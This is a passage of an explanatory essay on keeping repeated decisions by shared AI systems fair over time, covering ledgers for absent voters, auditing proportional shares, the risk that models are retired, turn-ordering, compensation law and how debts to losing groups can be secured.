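Many ledgers assume that everyone takes part every time. If the system treats an absent person as approving of nothing, it records a loss even when the result would have pleased them. Under Perpetual Consensus, an absent person's balance rises by 1 each round and never falls. Suppose one of the five pizza lovers misses the first ten dinners. She returns with a balance of 11, while the other seven people have 5 between them, so she can decide the next dinner alone.

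In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which an *artificial delegate* votes for each absent person. Each delegate was a simple statistical model that had learned from that person's earlier votes which features of an option they cared about. The researchers simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds, and ran the simulation 100 times. They compared full attendance, partial attendance without delegates, and partial attendance with delegates.

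Absence generally made people wait longer for a decision they liked and made influence less equal. It harmed Perpetual Consensus most, along with a similar rule that compares people's wins with their proportional share. The rule based on Phragmén's idea did better, with longer waits but slightly more equal influence. Plain majority voting sometimes became fairer, probably because enough of the majority were absent for the minority to win.

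With delegates, fairness stayed roughly stable until people missed more than half of the rounds, which left the delegates too few votes to learn from. The paper's introduction describes the results as typically no different from full attendance, but a later passage calls them significantly better. The first claim is more plausible because a delegate can only imitate the person it replaces. The simulated voters never changed their minds, so the test doesn't cover delegates that keep voting for something their voters no longer want.

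Freezing the balances of absent people would stop them from building up credit, but would leave someone who is ill without any influence while they are away. Whatever the remedy, the ledger should record absences separately from losses, so that an auditor can see whether a large balance comes from decisions that went against someone or from decisions they missed.

### Decisions that matter more than others

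Lackner, like Chandak and colleagues, counts each decision as 1 if a person approves of it and 0 if not, so a ledger can balance even if a group wins only the decisions that matter least. Suppose round 4 in the eight-round example is a holiday that matters ten times as much as any dinner. The curry group loses that round but still wins three of the eight, so the ledger shows that it is owed nothing. Weighted by importance, it has received 3 of 17 points, or 18% instead of its 37.5% share.

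Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this. The curry group's weight relative to the pizza group's is lowest just after the curry group wins, so an important decision in round 3 would almost certainly go against it. An auditor should compare each group's share of all decisions with its share of the important ones, and check who chose the order of the decisions.

Approvals, like comparisons, don't record how much people like an option. In the weekly example, suppose A and B both approve of the compromise as well as their own favourite. Lackner's rule then chooses the compromise every week, because everyone supports it, and each group gets 4 points a week. If both groups stop approving of the compromise, their favourites take turns under the rule and each group averages 5. The ledger doesn't show that both groups are better off this way in the long run, because it counts 4 points and 10 points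 as the same win.

Recording welfare in points would solve this, but it would give people a reason to exaggerate. Another approach, which Lackner attributes to the economist Alessandra Casella, lets people save votes and use them on the decisions they care about most. No one has to report a score, but a minority gets its fair share only if it judges well when to use its votes.

### Checking that the shares are fair

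An auditor with the full record still has to work out whether the decisions were fair to every group. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that this is hard even for a very modest standard, which requires only that any large enough group whose members agree in every round gets at least one decision that one of them likes.

The standard is hard to check because it protects every possible group, including ones that nobody has named. With 20 people there are about a million possible groups, and with 50 there are about a million billion. An auditor can easily confirm a complaint about a particular neglected group, but showing that no such group exists is *coNP-complete*, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every large case, even with only three options. Elkind and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would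 also solve the well-known hard problem of finding a large set of people in a network who all know each other. By contrast, when voters elect a whole committee at once, the equivalent standard is easy to check.

Auditing is easier in some cases, such as when new options may appear but none disappears, and people never change their minds about options they have already seen. An auditor can also agree on a list of groups in advance and count each one's wins, but this misses groups that nobody thought to list. If the system claims to follow a rule that provably gives proportional shares, such as the one based on Phragmén's idea, the auditor can rerun the rule on the recorded votes and compare the results. This takes little computing time, but it requires the developer to keep every vote, including votes for options that lost.

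## Estimating how long the system will last and what a claim on it is worth

A ledger can show that B is 4 points behind, but B receives those points only if the system keeps making decisions and using the ledger. The designer needs to estimate how likely that is before promising to repay anyone.

### Four events that can interrupt repayment

| Event | What happens to B's claim |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model and keeps the ledger | It survives, but the new model may estimate welfare differently, so 4 points may no longer mean the same thing |
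| The developer retrains the model and loses the ledger | It lapses |
| A successor replaces the model | It survives only if somebody transfers the ledger and the successor uses it |
| The operator, the organisation running the system, withdraws the service | No later decisions remain in which to repay it |

Stopping risk counts only events that end the promise to repay, so it can be much lower than the chance that the model changes. Suppose a system decides weekly, and its operator expects a retraining that loses the ledger once every two years, a successor every year that has an even chance of taking over the ledger, and a withdrawal once every five years. Counting half the successors, that makes 1.2 promise-ending events a year, or about 2.3% a week, so the promise lasts 43 weeks on average. If the operator stored the ledger outside the model and every new model used it, only withdrawal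 would end the promise, and the average would rise to five years. The estimate therefore depends on who holds the ledger, which is a separate question from who should guarantee the debt.

### How long models last

Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it may retire each of its Claude models, usually a year after release. The table compares those dates with what happened, using current and earlier versions of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page.

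| Model | Date of version | Earliest retirement | Notice given | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | March 2025 | 189 days | January 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | June 2024 | June 2025 | 76 days | October 28, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2026 | 62 days | June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 61 days | August 5, 2026 |
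| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 29, 2026 | 61 days | November 30, 2026 |

None of these models was retired before its earliest date, but lifetimes have become shorter. The three Claude 3 models from early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months, while the models from 2025 that Anthropic has already retired lasted 12 to 14.

The notice period has been less dependable than the earliest retirement date. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date and promised at least six months' notice for all but the oldest family. That promise covered Sonnet 3.5, but its users got 76 days' notice. By spring 2026, Anthropic was promising only 60 days, and the page listed "tentative" dates instead of guaranteed ones.

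Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and sets its own retirement dates. In its list from mid-May 2026, GPT-5.1 has a lifetime of 18 months and GPT-5.2, which came out a month later, has only 12, so the newer model is due to retire five months before the older one. One preview version of GPT-5.3 was due to last less than four months. Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run for a year after the original retires. Dates can also conflict between companies. Microsoft listed Claude Opus 4.1 as available until October 19, 2026, but Anthropic, which says its own page covers Microsoft's platform, retired the model on August 5.

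An operator can use these dates to estimate when it will need a replacement system, but they cover only planned retirements. A security incident, a court order or a bankruptcy can stop a system without notice, so there is some risk of a shutdown even before the earliest date.

### What a later turn is worth

Let *s* be the chance that the system survives from one decision to the next, so the stopping risk is 1 − *s*. If the risk is constant and the first decision is certain, the second happens with probability *s*, the third with probability *s*², and so on. The expected number of decisions is 1/(1 − *s*). For a system that decides weekly and lasts a year on average, *s* is 51/52, or about 0.981.

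Now suppose that the system chooses A's favourite for *m* decisions, then B's for *m*, and continues in this way. B's first turn starts only if the system survives A's, which has probability *s^m*. That turn is therefore worth

$$10\,(s^m+s^{m+1}+\dots+s^{2m-1})=\frac{10\,s^m(1-s^m)}{1-s}$$

Each later turn of B's starts 2*m* decisions after the one before, so its expected value is smaller by a factor of *s*²*^m*. Adding up all the turns gives B an expected total of

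$$\frac{10\,s^m}{(1-s)(1+s^m)}$$

A per-decision floor of 4 would give B 4 points in every decision, or 4/(1 − *s*) on average. B does better with the floor when

$$\frac{10\,s^m}{1+s^m}<4,\quad\text{which means}\quad s^m<\frac{2}{3}$$

B should therefore prefer the floor if its chance of getting a first turn is less than two-thirds. With a mean life of 52 decisions, the chance falls below that level once *m* reaches 21. The table shows some other turn lengths for the same system. The floor would give each group an expected 208 points.

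| Decisions per turn | Chance that B gets a first turn | A's expected total | B's expected total | Mean life at which B would do equally well with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 263 | 257 | 3 decisions |
| 4 | 93% | 270 | 250 | 10 |
| 13 | 78% | 293 | 227 | 33 |
| 26 | 60% | 324 | 196 | 65 |
| 52 | 36% | 381 | 139 | 129 |

For a long-lived system, turns longer than roughly two fifths of its mean life leave B worse off than the floor would. This limit also depends on how much the compromise gives each group. If it gave each group 4.9 points, B would prefer it once turns reached three weeks, but if it gave each only 1 point, B would accept turns of more than two years.

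The same calculation gives the value of a single debt. A repayment of *x* points due in *n* decisions is worth *x* times *s^n* now. For the system with a mean life of 52 decisions, 4 points due in 20 decisions are worth about 2.7 points now. The designer could promise 5.9 points instead to make up for the risk on average, but this would be only an expected guarantee, because B would get nothing if the system stopped first.

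Turnover reduces the value further. If 1% of B's members leave between decisions, someone who loses today has an 82% chance of still belonging to the group after 20 decisions. The system has a 68% chance of still running by then, so the chance that it can repay that person is about 55%. If the designer wants this chance to be at least 90%, the system has to repay within three decisions, compared with ten if turnover were the only risk.

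### Tossing a coin for the first turn

The group that goes second always expects less than the group that goes first. Deciding the order with a fair coin toss removes this bias, because each group then expects 260 points before the toss, however long the turns are. The floor would give each group less than that, so both might agree to the toss.

The two groups' outcomes can still be very different. With yearly turns, the winner of the toss expects 381 points and the loser 139. There is a 64% chance that the system stops before the loser's first turn, in which case the loser gets nothing. Ex ante and ex post contractualists would disagree about whether equal prospects before the toss justify this. The designer can avoid most of the dispute by shortening the turns, because if the groups alternate weekly, the winner's expected advantage falls from 242 points to about 5.

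### Choosing the order of turns

The order matters too, particularly if the system is unlikely to last long. Suppose *s* is 0.9, so that the system makes ten decisions on average. If the groups simply alternate, A's expected advantage over the first four decisions is

$$\text{ABAB:}\quad 10\,(1-0.9+0.81-0.729)=1.81$$

If B instead takes two turns in a row before A's second turn, the advantage nearly disappears:

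$$\text{ABBA:}\quad 10\,(1-0.9-0.81+0.729)=0.19$$

When the groups alternate, A goes first in every pair of decisions, so B always bears the extra risk. With ABBA, B goes first in the second pair. Following ABBA with BAAB, the same sequence with A and B swapped, balances the pairs again and leaves A only 0.07 points ahead over eight decisions, compared with 3.00 if the groups alternate. Repeatedly appending a swapped copy of the whole sequence produces the *Thue–Morse sequence*.

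Cooper and Dutle (2011), in *Greedy Galois Games*, found the same sequence in a problem about duels. Two duelists with equally poor aim want a fair firing order, so each shot goes to whoever has had less chance of winning so far. Cooper and Dutle proved that this order approaches Thue–Morse as the chance of a hit approaches zero. The same mathematics applies to an AI system that might stop, because a later shot happens only if every earlier one missed, just as a later decision happens only if the system is still running. In Shallit (2026), *The speed of convergence in the Cooper-Dutle dueling game*, one player's advantage is the probability of a hit multiplied by the alternating sum of powers from the calculations above.

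Shallit also calculated that the two orders agree for the first 20 turns when *s* is 0.9. For a system with a mean life of 52 decisions, his formula gives 96 turns, or nearly two years of weekly decisions. The designer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to choose an order. ABBA also gives A a smaller advantage than ABAB over four decisions for any constant risk. Planning further ahead could bring the groups even closer to equal. Cooper and Dutle cite a result by Sinan Güntürk implying that some other orders are closer to equal than Thue–Morse when the risk is very low.

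Sometimes a system has already favoured one group by mistake. Khovanova and Madhavarapu (2026), in *Fair Duels after a False Start*, calculated the fair continuation after A has taken the first two turns. When the risk is very low, B should take the next two turns, then go first in each of the next four pairs. Both sides have had two turns by the end of round 4, but B's came in rounds 3 and 4 rather than 1 and 2, so B has waited four rounds longer in total. Each pair in which B goes first recovers one of those rounds. Compensation based only on the number of turns would stop after B's first two, without making up for the delay.

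If turns are long, shortening them helps more than reordering them. If the system with a mean life of 52 weeks gives each group half a year at a time, A's expected advantage over four turns is 111 points under ABAB and 52 under ABBA. If the groups alternate every week instead, A's expected advantage over the system's whole life is only about 5 points.

### Staying fair after every day

These calculations compare averages for only two groups. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, from February 2026, instead requires an assignment to be fair after every day, however likely the system is to stop. Each day, *n* people each get a different one of *n* items, such as chores that range from easy to hard. After *n* days, each person should have had every item once, and the difficulty is keeping the assignment fair until then.

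The paper proposes a condition called *full balance*. With six people, for example, everyone must have had at least one of the best three items after two days. After three days, everyone must have had at least one of the best two and at least two of the best four. The same pattern continues until the last day. A schedule that meets this condition exists for up to 11 people, but not for 12 or for any number above 61. A slightly weaker condition can be met for up to 12 people, but not for any number above 108.

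Both conditions keep everyone within about one item of a proportional share after every day, as long as people agree on which items are better. More exactly, exchanging a person's worst item for the best one would bring them up to their share. This holds no matter how much better one item is than another. But a shortfall of one item can matter a great deal, as it does to B after A's first turn in the weekly example.

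ABAB and ABBA both pass this kind of test, since the groups are equal after every second decision and one turn apart otherwise. But under ABAB, A is never behind, while under ABBA each group is sometimes ahead, and the test doesn't detect this difference. So a designer can use daily balance to limit the gap that actually occurs, and the order of turns to keep the risk of being behind from always falling on the same group.

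The paper's conditions count from the first day. A stricter version would require at least one good item in every run of consecutive days, which would matter for somebody who joins halfway through and has received none of the earlier items. However, this version already fails with 12 people.

### Making a fixed budget last for an unknown time

An uncertain end date causes a more serious problem when a scheme repays groups from a limited fund instead of through later decisions. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2023) studies a decision-maker who has a fixed budget and receives requests one at a time. The requests will stop at some point between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the decision-maker must choose how much to spend on each one without knowing when.

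The result applies even in a very simple case, where every request is the same and spending *x* on it brings a reward of *x^r*, with *r* between 0 and 1. Extra spending on one request brings less and less, so the best plan in hindsight spreads the budget evenly up to the actual end. Balseiro and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a share of that hindsight optimum larger than

$$\frac{1}{\left(1+(1-r)^{1/r}\ln\frac{t_2}{t_1}+\ln\frac{t_1}{t_1+1}\right)^{r}}$$

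In the worst case, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln(*t*₂/*t*₁), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. If *t*₁ is large and *r* takes its least favourable value, no method can guarantee more than about 92% when the longest possible life is twice the shortest, 78% when it is ten times the shortest, and 66% when it is a hundred times. If the system's life has no maximum, no method can guarantee a positive share.

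The logarithm comes from having to be ready for every end date. Balseiro and colleagues give a simple schedule that guarantees a share of 1/(1 + ln(*t*₂/*t*₁)). It spends that share of the budget evenly up to *t*₁. At each later time *t*, it spends the same share of what an even plan ending at *t* would spend per period. These amounts shrink as 1/*t*, and the sum of 1/*t* from *t*₁ to *t*₂ is approximately ln(*t*₂/*t*₁).

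For example, a city might set aside £100,000 to compensate neighbourhoods that lose out under an AI system expected to last between one and four years. The schedule would spend about £42,000 in the first year, £29,000 in the second, £17,000 in the third and £12,000 in the fourth. If the system stopped after a year, more than half the fund would remain unspent, but spending it all in the first year would leave nothing for later losses if the system continued.

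When the requests might stop anywhere between 10 and 100, a plan for any single stopping point can guarantee at most 32% of the best result possible in hindsight, while the best schedule that Balseiro and colleagues compute guarantees about 54% if the budget is large enough. Their method can also use a forecast of when the requests will stop. The designer chooses what share to guarantee if the forecast is wrong, and the method then does as well as that guarantee allows if the forecast is right.

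This theorem is only an analogy for repaying groups through later decisions. Each payment shrinks the city's fund, but choosing B's favourite this week doesn't use up next week's choice. Alternating every week therefore keeps the groups within 10 points of each other however long the system lasts, and requires no estimate of *t*₁ or *t*₂. The theorem also compares total rewards, not what each group receives. It applies more directly when a system can make only a limited number of exceptions, or when groups receive money.

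### Restarting with longer horizons

Some decision rules require the number of rounds in advance. The *doubling method* lets a designer use them when that number is unknown. The system first applies the rule with a planned length of, say, 16 rounds. If the system is still running after those, it restarts the rule with a planned length of 32 rounds, then 64, and so on.

*What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) studies this method for systems that learn which of several options is best by trying them. A system's shortfall is the difference between its total reward and what it would have earned by always using the best option. If the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, doubling the horizon at each restart preserves that rate but makes the limit on the shortfall about 3.4 times larger. If the shortfall grows only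 with the logarithm of the number of decisions, doubling makes it grow with the square of the logarithm, because the system has to learn everything again after each restart. Making the horizons grow much faster avoids this.

Doubling works when earlier decisions don't restrict later ones. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) uses it for options that improve with use, spending half of each stretch on testing the options and half on applying the results. But Balseiro and colleagues explain that doubling fails when requests share a budget. A method planned for 16 requests aims to spend the whole budget on them, leaving nothing for the next 32.

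Some voting rules that could repay groups guarantee proportional shares only if the number of rounds is known. Doubling makes these rules usable because the system can apply them separately to each stretch. If a rule guarantees a group its share of a stretch rounded down, the group loses less than one decision to rounding in each completed stretch. But the system may end before the last stretch is complete, and that stretch can be longer than all the earlier ones together.

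Doubling the length of turns would be a mistake. Suppose A takes the first half of each stretch and B the second half, with stretches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 decisions. If the system stops halfway through the last stretch, B has had 15 of the 46 decisions, an average of about 3.3 points per decision, compared with 4 under the compromise. Besson and Kaufmann warn that a learning system performs terribly if it restarts after short stretches, because each restart discards what it learned. Turn-taking involves no learning, so short turns of equal length are safer.

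### How much advance notice helps

Advance notice can recover much of the value lost to an unknown end date. Wang, Nourmohammadi Sigaroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop Matters*, consider someone selling a fixed amount of energy while the price changes. Suppose the highest possible price is ten times the lowest. If trading can end without warning, the seller can be guaranteed at most 30% of what they could have earned with hindsight. If the seller gets enough notice to sell whatever is left, the guarantee rises to 48%. If the seller can sell everything at once, knowing from the start that there will be exactly ten chances to sell raises it only to about 50%.

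The notice has to be long enough for the operator to repay a group's losses. In the weekly example, with the compromise as the baseline, B loses 4 points whenever the system chooses A's favourite and recovers 6 whenever it chooses B's. Sixty days' notice leaves time for eight weekly decisions. If all eight go to B's favourite, B recovers 48 points, the amount it loses during 12 weeks of A's favourite. So if A's turns last no longer than 12 weeks, B can be back at its baseline by the end, wherever in the cycle the notice arrives. Six months' notice would allow turns of up to 39 weeks. Both figures assume that the operator starts repaying at once. Anthropic announces retirements on its website and emails some of its customers, so the affected groups may not know that their last chance of repayment has started.

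### When the estimate is wrong

A designer who expects the system to last a year might choose quarterly turns of 13 weeks, which give B an expected 227 points, compared with 208 from the floor. If the mean life is actually half a year, quarterly turns give B an expected total of about 98, compared with 104 from the floor. Quarterly turns leave B at least as well off as the floor only if the mean life is at least 33 weeks, whereas weekly turns require a mean life of three weeks. The designer should therefore check the proposed turn length against the shortest plausible lifetime as well as the best estimate.

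Averaging over estimates of the system's life can hide how badly B might do. Suppose the mean life is equally likely to be 10 weeks or 94. The average is still 52, and with quarterly turns B's expected total is about 229, more than the floor would provide. But if the shorter estimate is correct, B can expect only 20 points, half the floor. An operator that controls the retirement date may also know which estimate is right, and it has a reason to favor the longer one if it prefers to defer losses. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence such as contracts, funding and the model's published dates.

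### When the risk changes over time

Anthropic's retirement dates suggest that the risk of a planned retirement is low before the earliest date and rises sharply afterwards, although a constant risk is easier to calculate with. Suppose a system that decides weekly is certain to run for 52 weeks and then lasts another nine weeks on average. If the groups take half-year turns, B receives its whole first turn and expects about 264 points in total, compared with 244 from the floor. A designer who assumed a constant risk with the same mean life of 61 weeks would calculate only 240 points for B and wrongly choose the floor.

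The same schedule becomes very risky after the first year. A's next half-year turn would start just as the risk of retirement rises, and B would have only about a 5% chance of getting another turn. With nine weeks left on average, B should prefer the floor to turns of four weeks or more. An operator that knows the earliest retirement date can therefore use longer turns before that date, make sure no group is still owed anything by then, and switch to much shorter turns afterward.

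Knowing how the stopping risk changes can also help a system decide whether to put effort into something whose benefits come later. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Online Stochastic Allocation with Increasing Returns*, study a seller who must assign each new customer to a product without knowing how many more will arrive. Each sale makes the next sale of the same product more valuable, though by less each time. A shared AI system faces a similar choice if it gets better at serving a group with practice, for example by learning a minority language. If the seller knows nothing about when customers will stop arriving, Sun and Lin's methods guarantee 25% of the best total value possible in hindsight, or 39% if they can use randomness. If the seller knows the probabilities of when arrivals will stop, and the stopping risk never falls, another method guarantees 50% without randomness.

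The risk that the operator will abandon the system can also fall over time. An operator may drop a pilot within weeks but keep a service for years once it has become part of daily work. The group that waits first then bears most of the risk, and its claim will look safer than it is if the estimate is based on how long established systems have lasted. The operator should estimate the risk separately for the pilot period and keep turns short until that period is over.

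## Securing repayment when the system is retrained or replaced

Even a good estimate of how long a system will last doesn't ensure that B will be repaid. While B waits its turn, it is like an *unsecured creditor*, someone who has lent money without taking anything as security. If a borrower goes bankrupt, secured lenders can sell the house or machinery pledged to them, while unsecured lenders share whatever is left, which may be nothing.

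In some ways B is worse off than a bank. A bank chooses whether to lend and at what interest rate, but B may have had no choice, and it can't refuse further credit while the system keeps deciding for it. The operator may also gain if the debt lapses. Suppose A's members bring in most of the revenue, so the operator loses money every week that B gets its favourite. If the operator retrains the model just after A's turn and doesn't carry the ledger over, it avoids that loss, though it may also have had good reasons for retraining.

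### When late payment becomes a wrong

Governments also take things from people and promise to pay later. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", but it doesn't specify when the government must pay.

In 1884, Congress authorised the Southern Kansas Railway to build a line through the Indian Territory, including Cherokee Nation land. Referees appointed by the president awarded the Nation $93 a mile for the main line and $36 a mile for a branch, about $7,350 in all. The Nation rejected the award and asked a court to stop the railway or, failing that, to order full compensation.

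In *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway* (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop a railway from entering the Cherokee Nation's land before paying for it. The Court held that payment could come later if the owner already had a "reasonable, certain, and adequate" means of obtaining compensation. The Nation could have a new trial on the amount. To enter the land before that trial ended, the railway had to deposit twice the award with the trial court, and offering the money was not enough. The Nation also kept its title until it received full payment. The Court recognized that the railway might become insolvent and owe more than the deposit, but thought it unreasonable to demand absolute certainty.

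A promise of later decisions from an AI system usually gives B much less security for repayment than the Cherokee had. The operator sets nothing aside, no outsider can settle a dispute about the amount, and A keeps the benefit of its turn whatever happens. The case is also a poor model in one respect, because the Cherokee had no power to refuse the railway. The court described them as "wards of the nation" and rejected their claim that only they could authorise it.

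More than a century later, the court returned to the question of when an owner's claim begins. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania, where a township officer found several old grave markers. The township told her she was violating a local ordinance that required cemeteries to stay open to the public during the day. She sued in federal court, arguing that the ordinance took her property. A 1985 precedent required her to seek compensation under state law first, but under a 2005 decision, losing in state court would generally bar her federal claim.

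In *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), five of the nine justices overruled the 1985 precedent. They held that a government violates an owner's rights as soon as it takes property without paying, and that the owner has a claim from that moment. Paying later remedies the violation but doesn't undo it. The government owes the property's value at the time of the taking, plus interest. If it repeals the rule that took the property, it still owes compensation for the time the rule was in force. But the majority did not require governments to pay in advance, and said that courts would not normally stop a taking if the owner could obtain compensation afterwards.

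Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that a government commits a violation only if it both takes property and fails to pay for it. The constitution forbids a police officer to use excessive force even if the victim is compensated later, but it allows a government to take property for a fair price. She concluded that a government with a reliable way of paying does nothing wrong unless it denies the owner that payment. Kagan also objected that officials often can't know in advance whether a regulation will count as a taking, so the majority's rule would make lawbreakers of well-meaning officials.

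The two opinions disagree about whether the operator wrongs B while B waits for repayment. The majority's reasoning implies that the operator wrongs B with the first uncompensated loss, and that repayment is the remedy. The dissent's reasoning implies that the operator does nothing wrong while it has a reliable way to repay B, but wrongs B if it refuses to repay or lets the means of repayment disappear. The dissent's view suits ordinary turn-taking better, because B has no right to choose the restaurant every week, while the majority's view suits losses that involve a right.

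The disagreement matters less for the ledger, because under both opinions the debt and interest are calculated from the date of the loss. The operator should record B's claim on that date, and if retraining later corrects a bias towards A, it still owes B for earlier decisions. The 1890 test also requires the means of repayment to exist beforehand. An operator that defers B's losses without them fails the test immediately, even if it sincerely intends to repay. B can use the standard as a guide but can't sue under it, because takings law protects property and a turn at choosing a restaurant isn't property.

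### A promise to workers that lapsed

A promise that depends on ordinary legislation is easier to end. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, in the same law that gave the president new powers to cut tariffs. TAA was meant to pay some of the compensation that the Kaldor–Hicks test leaves hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (2013) explains that supporters thought the government owed something to people harmed by its decision to open trade, and expected assistance to reduce opposition to freer trade. Critics asked why these workers deserved more help than people who lost their jobs for other reasons, and doubted that anyone could accurately measure the harm from a tariff cut.

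The Department of Labor approved workers in groups, after an investigator had decided whether imports or a move abroad had cost them their jobs. They could then receive retraining worth about $10,000 a year for two years, and about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits while they trained, according to Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

Many workers who might have benefited from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) never did. Hyman cites research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that workers hurt by Chinese competition turned to disability insurance rather than TAA. The National Skills Coalition's *How the Losers in America's Trade Policies Got Left Behind* describes a closed factory where every worker qualified. Six years later, only about 35 had gone back to college, finished a degree or completed vocational training. A single factory is weak evidence.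 Still, an AI system can avoid part of the problem by repaying groups automatically instead of waiting for them to apply.

TAA did help the workers it reached. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and cases were assigned to them largely by chance. Hyman used this to compare similar workers in records of about 300,000 people. Those who took the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who hadn't retrained. By then, they no longer earned more per year.

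An earlier evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), was much less favourable. It compared participants with similar people who claimed only unemployment benefits, and found little effect on whether they were working or studying. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, took this as evidence that the programme was ineffective and costly. But the evaluation followed people for only four years, and they had lost their jobs just before a deep recession, so many finished training when there was little work. Hyman's longer study is better evidence of what TAA did for workers, but its results are less favourable on cost, since his lower estimate of the annual return on the money spent was between 0% and 9.1%.

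The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme lapsed because the 2015 law that renewed it also set an end date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), a phased termination began on July 1, 2022. People already receiving benefits could keep them, but the Department of Labor could approve no new groups. Workers in already approved groups also lost their eligibility if they still had their jobs on June 30. The department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists about 1,925 of these workers at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

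By March 2025, the U.S. Department of Labor had 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it was not allowed to investigate. All but 28 had arrived after the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme ended. In early September 2026, the department still could not accept or decide petitions. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the House that March, would repeal the 2015 law's "snapback" clause, which returned the programme to narrower rules.

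In 2011, Democratic leaders treated the renewal of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as a condition for passing trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea. The agreements stayed in force after the assistance ended. A designer can avoid that imbalance by making A's advantage depend on B's repayment. If the ledger lapses, the system should no longer be allowed to choose A's favourite.

### What a promise is worth without enforcement

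A promise that no outsider can enforce is credible only up to the amount its maker would lose by breaking it. Economists call an arrangement that survives on this basis a *self-enforcing agreement*. For example, neighbouring farmers may help each other after bad harvests without a written contract. A farmer who has a good year is tempted to keep the whole harvest and stop taking part.

The economist Narayana Kocherlakota analysed this problem in 1996. A farmer stays only if the future help they expect is worth at least what they would gain by leaving. If it is worth less, the best available arrangement lets the farmer keep just enough extra to stay. That amount depends on how attractive leaving is now, regardless of what the farmer owed from earlier years, so the old debt is effectively written off. This is a problem for B, because the group or operator with the best alternatives can get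 its debts reduced.

Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall tested a model of this kind in 2002 with data from three Indian villages. It explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income, but not why some households consumed so much more than others. This is reasonable evidence that limited trust affects how much people share, though the relationship between an AI operator and a group of users is much less equal than the one between two farmers.

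For an operator, the limit on credible debt is roughly

$$D\le \frac{s}{1-s}\,v$$

where *D* is the cost of repaying B, *v* is what the operator gains from B's cooperation in each later decision, *s* is the chance of surviving from one decision to the next, and *s*/(1 − *s*) is the expected number of later decisions. Suppose B's members bring in £200 a week after costs and would leave if the operator defaulted. If the system is expected to make 51 more weekly decisions, the operator has up to £10,200 to lose, so it has a reason to honour debts that cost less than that.

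If the operator then announces that the service will close in eight weeks, it has only £1,600 to lose. Advance notice gives it time to repay B but less reason to do so. The limit may be close to zero from the start if B's members are residents who can't stop using the city's system. The operator might still worry about its reputation, but B can't rely on that if few people know about the debt.

The same reasoning applies if A and B run the system themselves. Suppose they take turns of *m* weeks, and if either breaks the agreement, both will accept only the compromise from then on. At the start of B's turn, A will keep the agreement if

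$$\frac{10\,s^m}{(1-s)(1+s^m)}\ \ge\ 10+\frac{4s}{1-s}$$

The left side is what A expects to get by waiting for its next turn and those after it. The right side is what it gets by taking its favourite now, worth 10, and receiving 4 a week afterwards. When the groups alternate weekly, A has a reason to wait if the system's mean life is at least nine weeks. With a mean life of 52 weeks, the agreement holds for turns of up to 18 weeks.

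Even this arrangement can fail if it has a fixed end date. If the last decision belongs to B, A has nothing to lose by taking it. If B expects this, it has less reason to respect A's turn just before, and the same reasoning weakens cooperation in each earlier week. The final turns therefore need outside enforcement, even if the groups have cooperated for years.

### Promises that outlast a model

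A company can make promises that outlast any one of its models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company has to retire older models because the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic promises to keep the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, for at least as long as the company exists. This covers every model it has released publicly and every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on.

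Anthropic also promises to interview each model when it is deprecated and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. It doesn't promise to act on them, but after a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, it responded to the model's requests by developing a standard interview procedure and publishing a trial version of a support page for users who were changing models. Anthropic describes storing the weights as a small, low-cost step, which makes its promise to keep them easier to believe.

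None of this creates a debt to groups of citizens. Suppose a city uses a Claude model to set park hours, and Anthropic retires the model when the runners are two months ahead of the footballers. Anthropic would still have the weights, but the model would no longer set the park's hours, and the commitments don't oblige anyone to keep the city's ledger or repay the footballers. The city would have to make its own promise, saying who is owed what and who must repay it if the model changes.

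### Ways to secure the debt

The table shows which problems each form of security can deal with on its own.

| Security | The model's records are lost | A successor ignores the debt | The service closes with notice | The service closes suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger outside the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty on successors | No | Yes | No | No |
| Settlement during the notice period | No | Yes, if finished in time | Yes, if there is enough time | No |
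| Extra credit for delay | No | No | No | No |
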